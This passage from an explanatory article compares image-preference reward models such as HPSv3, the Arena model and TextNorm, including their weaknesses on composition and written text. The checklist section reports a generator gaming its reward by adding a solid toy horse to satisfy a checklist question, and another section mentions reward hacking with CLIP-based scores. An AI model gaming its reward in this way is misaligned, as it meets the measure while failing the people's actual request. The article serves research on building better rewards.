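Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are scores for the two images, each drawn from a normal distribution with that image's mean and spread, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over these draws.

A wide spread pulls this probability toward one half, which softens the penalty for a wrong prediction on pairs where annotators themselves are unreliable.

The training data changed too. HPDv3 adds images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, 57,759 high-quality photographs, and choices by users of the image generator Midjourney. Apart from the Midjourney pairs, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with very high agreement.

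HPSv3 predicts 72.8% of human choices correctly on the Pick-a-Pic test set, 85.4% on HPDv2's and 76.9% on HPDv3's. It leads PickScore by 2.3, 5.6 and 11.3 percentage points on these tests, and HPSv2 by 9.0, 2.1 and 11.6 points.

To separate the effect of the backbone from that of the data, Ma and colleagues also trained CLIP's ViT-H/14 and a smaller Qwen model under the same conditions as HPSv3. The table combines those results with their tests of the older models.

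| Backbone | Preference data | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | none | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (PickScore) | Pick-a-Pic | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (HPSv2) | HPDv2 | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | HPSv3's data | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | HPSv3's data | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (HPSv3) | HPSv3's data | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

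Training on HPDv3 raised CLIP ViT-H/14 from 48.6% to 63.5% on that dataset's test set. Older preference data had helped CLIP at least as much, since PickScore and HPSv2 scored slightly higher without training on HPDv3. The larger Qwen2-VL-7B reached 76.9% with the same data. The new loss explains little of the difference between the two models, since Qwen2-VL-7B reached 76.3% with an ordinary ranking loss.

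But Qwen2-VL-2B also processes the image and the prompt together in one network, and it was about level with CLIP, so joint processing alone doesn't explain the advantage. The improvement came with the larger model, which may have learned more before preference training began. The comparison may also be a little unfair to CLIP, because a learning rate that suits a model with 7 billion parameters may not suit one with about 1 billion.

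These tests measure agreement with people's choices, not CLIP's two weaknesses. If the choices in the test pairs rarely depend on how objects are arranged or on written words, a model could score 76.9% and still have both weaknesses. A new backbone also doesn't remove acquired biases, since HPSv3 still favors attractive faces.

Ma and colleagues also used several scores to steer image generation. They used each score to pick the best of four generators, then to pick that generator's best image. The generator partly covered this image with noise and redrew it, and they repeated the selection and redrawing for several rounds. With PickScore, the images became oversaturated and drifted from the prompt. Images chosen with HPSv3 stayed closer to the prompt, and people preferred them to those chosen with ImageReward in 87% of comparisons. This experiment can't separate the effect of the backbone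 from that of the data.

### More votes

The reward model that Ban and colleagues trained for the image-comparison site Arena goes further in the same direction. Its backbone is Qwen3.6-27B, with a single added layer that converts the network's state after the image into a score. The model was trained on roughly 5 million votes from April 2025 to June 2026, covering more than 100 generators. During training, they slightly varied every image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and added noise, to make the score less sensitive to these surface properties.

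They then tested how much the number of votes matters with the backbone held fixed. They trained FLUX.2-dev with each of several versions of the reward model, taken from different points in its training, along with checklists that test agreement with the prompt. With Gemini as the judge, the trained generator beat the original in 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had been trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. With PickScore as the reward model in the same setup, the figure was 58.1%.

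The new reward model's apparent advantage here depends on the judge. When GPT-5.4 judged the same generators, the PickScore version won 61.1% of comparisons with the original and the Arena version won 56.1%. The judges also disagreed when each reward was used without the checklists. Gemini gave 50.7% for the Arena reward and 46.1% for PickScore, while GPT-5.4 gave 41.7% for Arena and 51.7% for PickScore. A backbone 27 times the size of ViT-H/14 and about nine times as many votes did not produce a reward that gave better training results under both judges.

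### Keeping the image encoder and changing the comparison

The VQAScore comparison comes closer to changing one part at a time. Lin and colleagues built CLIP-FlanT5 by following LLaVA-1.5's training recipe, with the same CLIP image encoder and the same 665,000 question-and-answer examples, but a different language model. Their CLIP baseline also uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so all three systems have much the same image encoder. The Winoground group scores are 7.8% for CLIP, 29.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and 46.0% for CLIP-FlanT5.

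The image encoder must therefore record enough about the arrangement of a scene for a better method of comparison to use. Koishigarina and colleagues similarly found that one matrix between CLIP's two encoders restores much of the link between objects and their colors. The result for the language models is less precise because they read the vectors of individual patches, which may contain details that CLIP's single image vector lacks, and also learned from many questions about images.

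Lin and colleagues suspect that CLIP-FlanT5 does better than LLaVA-1.5 because its language model lets the question influence how it processes the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the image comes before the question, so the question can't affect how the model processes it. But FlanT5 was also trained on more than 400 language datasets, so CLIP-FlanT5's advantage could come from understanding the sentence better.

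How the question is asked matters just as much. Lin and colleagues tried CLIP-FlanT5 with three methods that split a caption into smaller questions and combine the answers. The group score fell from 46.0% to between 9.8% and 16.0%, below the 16.7% expected from random scores. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", one method generated the question "is the someone talking on the phone?", whose answer doesn't show who is angry. A network that can tell two arrangements apart can still fail if the questions it is given leave out the arrangement.

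### Where each weakness lies

The LLaVA models keep CLIP's image encoder but replace its cosine comparison with a language model. They do better on composition, but words written in an image can still mislead them. This suggests that CLIP's errors on composition come from the cosine comparison, while its errors on images containing words come from the encoder. Turning off a few attention heads in the encoder greatly reduces the effect of written words, which supports this explanation.

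Other evidence complicates this division. In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, LLaVA models resisted handwritten notes better than the CLIP model that supplies their image encoder, and the largest LLaVA model did best by far. A better model for interpreting the encoder's output therefore helps with written words too. But replacing LLaVA-1.5's encoder with one that resists written words better did not help.

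Google's Gemma 3 models are further evidence that the weakness can also arise after the encoder. The three sizes share one SigLIP image encoder, a variant of CLIP trained with a different loss. Tested alone, SigLIP encoders of about that size name the object in 84% to 89% of the photographs with notes. Gemma 3 scores 58.1% with 4 billion parameters, 52.0% with 12 billion and 81.7% with 27 billion. The two smaller models do far worse than SigLIP encoders do alone.

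There is more than one way to repair the typographic fault, even in CLIP itself. For example, the matrix that Afzali and colleagues trained can reduce the fault without changing either encoder.

| Change | Image encoder | Composition | Written words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off attention heads | changed | no result found | large improvement |
| Train a matrix between the encoders | unchanged | large improvement on simple scenes | can shift the answer from the word to the object |
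| Replace the cosine with a small language model | unchanged | large improvement | some improvement |
| Use a much larger language model | unchanged | no result found | large improvement |
| Give LLaVA-1.5 a more resistant encoder | changed | no result found | no improvement |

The first half of the division is well supported. CLIP's image encoder records simple arrangements, but the cosine fails to use them. The encoder also records written words, which are often useful, and the error comes from treating a written name as proof that the object is there. A repair can remove this information before the comparison, by turning off heads, or keep it from raising the score.

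Both faults can be reduced by fairly small changes in how CLIP's vectors line up, and fine-tuning, which produced PickScore and HPSv2, can make changes of that size. The dual-encoder design alone therefore does not explain why PickScore did not improve on Winoground. The training data is the more likely obstacle, because it has no examples of choosing which of two prompts fits an image.

### TextNorm

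Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, add this missing question after training. Their method, TextNorm, leaves the preference model unchanged and scores the image under several other prompts as well. For a prompt $x_0$, an image $y$ and contrasting prompts $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the new score is

$$r^X(x_0,y)=\frac{\exp\big(r(x_0,y)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(r(x_0,y)/\tau\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\big(r(x_j,y)/\tau\big)}$$

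where $r$ is the original score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the result responds to differences. If a contrasting prompt scores nearly as high as the real one, the image gets less credit.

The invented Winoground scores for the lightbulb show what this can do. For "some plants surrounding a lightbulb", the right photo scored 27 and the wrong one 29. With the captions reversed, they scored 25 and 31. Using the reversed caption as the only contrast and $\tau=1$, the right photo now gets

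$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{25}}\approx0.88$$

and the wrong one gets $e^{29}/(e^{29}+e^{31})\approx0.12$. The order is now correct.

TextNorm compares prompts for the same image, so anything that raises the image's score equally under every prompt cancels out. In the earlier notation, the gap between the two captions is $2(p+q)$ for the right image and $2(p-q)$ for the wrong one. TextNorm therefore ranks the right image higher whenever $q$ is positive, however large the advantage $a$ that one image has under both captions. It can reveal sensitivity to arrangement only if the model already has some.

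It also cancels some of what preference training added. If an image scores higher under every prompt because it is attractive, it loses that advantage, whether or not people wanted attractiveness to count. An image that contains the prompt's word as written text keeps the credit for it, because the text raises the score for that prompt in particular. For a lamp labeled "knife", contrasting "a knife" with "a spoon" would leave the false credit in place. A contrast such as "a lamp with the word knife beside it" might help, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

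#### How the contrasting prompts work in practice

Simple rules are enough to write the contrasts for some prompts, such as changing "three dogs" to "two dogs" or "four dogs". For others, Kim and colleagues showed GPT-4 typical mistakes of image generators and had it write the contrasts. Their examples for "a blue bird and a brown bear" include a blue bear with a brown bear and no bird.

They also report scores for two images generated from the prompt "a deer and an orange". CLIP, BLIP-2 and ImageReward all give image A its highest score with that prompt and image B its highest score with some other prompt, which suggests that only A matches the original.

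| Prompt | PickScore, A | PickScore, B | ImageReward, A | ImageReward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a deer and an orange | 0.232 | 0.228 | 1.750 | 0.377 |
| a deer | 0.207 | 0.220 | −0.028 | 1.097 |
| a deer and two oranges | 0.236 | 0.222 | 0.867 | −0.906 |
| a deer-like orange | 0.221 | 0.222 | 1.454 | 0.125 |
| an orange-like deer | 0.222 | 0.224 | 1.023 | 0.225 |

With $\tau=0.01$ for PickScore, which corresponds to CLIP's usual scaling factor, the normalized scores are 0.305 for A and 0.311 for B. Normalization reverses PickScore's small preference for A because PickScore scores A even higher for two oranges. With $\tau=1$, ImageReward gives 0.356 for A and 0.201 for B. Averaged over the two models, the scores are 0.331 for A and 0.256 for B, so A again scores higher.

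Kim and colleagues use such a combination of PickScore and ImageReward as their main version of TextNorm. For some prompts, they also subtract a penalty when the two models disagree. They tested it on 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 that three annotators had judged on how well they matched the prompt. The table shows how often a good image scores above a bad one for the same prompt, where guessing gives 0.5.

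| Prompts | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.671 | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Counting | 0.595 | 0.657 | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Two objects | 0.717 | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.844 |

Most of the improvement comes from combining PickScore with ImageReward. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore scored 0.764 alone, 0.780 with TextNorm, and 0.822 when Kim and colleagues added ImageReward. With random contrasting prompts, PickScore fell to 0.641, so the choice of contrasts matters.

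The small gain for PickScore alone doesn't show how much TextNorm could help with composition. The two-object prompts have the form "a cat and a dog", so a model can judge them just by recognizing the animals. Prompts that swap colors or roles would test composition better. The CLIP in the table is also the small ViT-B/32, so comparing its scores with PickScore's doesn't show what PickScore gained from preference training.

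When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images that TextNorm had selected, annotators preferred the results for agreement with the prompt about twice as often as those of the other models, and image quality was similar. Reinforcement learning improved agreement even more but made the images look worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because they had tuned TextNorm on ratings of agreement. Another likely reason is that TextNorm cancels out an image's general appeal.

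### Comparisons and checklists

Later methods have replaced the single score in other ways. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) has a vision-language model compare the generated images in pairs, and rewards each image for the share of comparisons it wins. On a test of how well images match their prompts, FLUX.1-dev trained this way scored 5.84% higher overall than with the best single-score reward, and 12.69% higher on rendering requested text. By contrast, adding HPSv2's score to CLIP's only partly reduced reward hacking, which is unsurprising because both scores come from CLIP models.

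*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) replaces the score with a weighted list of written rules. Developers can read these rules, whereas a preference for bright colors or a certain style stays hidden in a single score until a generator exploits it.

Ban and colleagues keep the preference score and add checklists. With Gemini as the judge, adding questions about the requested content raised the PickScore generator's win rate from 46.1% to 57.7%, and the Arena generator's from 50.7% to 58.9%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the PickScore generator gained only 2 points and the Arena generator gained 14. Which generator gained more depended on the judge, so the results don't show that CLIP in particular causes poor agreement with prompts.

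A checklist can introduce its own errors. One prompt asked for toys formed only by the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator added a solid wooden horse, presumably because a visible toy made the checklist question easier to answer "yes". Ban and colleagues therefore added questions about unwanted content, but only for prompts that must be followed strictly. In blind votes on Arena's public leaderboard, the full method raised FLUX.2-dev's rating by 69 points, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original.

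### What the repairs cost

| Repair | Main cost | Tried on a preference model? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off attention heads | seconds of computation and 1,280 images | no result found; tested on plain CLIP |
| Training on caption pairs, or a matrix between the encoders | captions with known errors and short training | no result found; tested on plain CLIP |
| TextNorm | contrasting prompts and extra scoring | yes, PickScore and ImageReward |
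| HPSv3 | two passes of training on 48 A800 processors | yes, as a new model |
| Arena reward model | about 5 million votes and a 27-billion-parameter network | yes, as a new model |
| VQAScore's CLIP-FlanT5 | an 11-billion-parameter language model | no preference training involved |
| Checklists | about 18 content questions per prompt | yes, alongside PickScore and the Arena model |

The new backbones take much more computation to train than PickScore, which took less than an hour on eight processors. They are also slower to run, which matters when every image used to train a generator must be scored. Ban and colleagues generated 1,152 images in each of 150 rounds. At an average of 18 questions per image, the content checklist alone could require about 3 million answers from a 27-billion-parameter model.

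TextNorm suits PickScore particularly well because PickScore encodes images and texts separately. To score 1,000 images under a prompt and 20 contrasting prompts, PickScore encodes 1,000 images and 21 texts, then multiplies the resulting vectors. ImageReward processes each image together with each prompt, so it needs 21,000 passes.

Turning off attention heads would add no computation during scoring, and PickScore has the same architecture as the ViT-H/14 on which the method already works. The main risk is that PickScore would get worse at judging text that a prompt asks for or at predicting people's choices. If its accuracy on Pick-a-Pic's test set stayed near 70.5% without those heads, that would mean reading the words in images contributed little to predicting what users liked.
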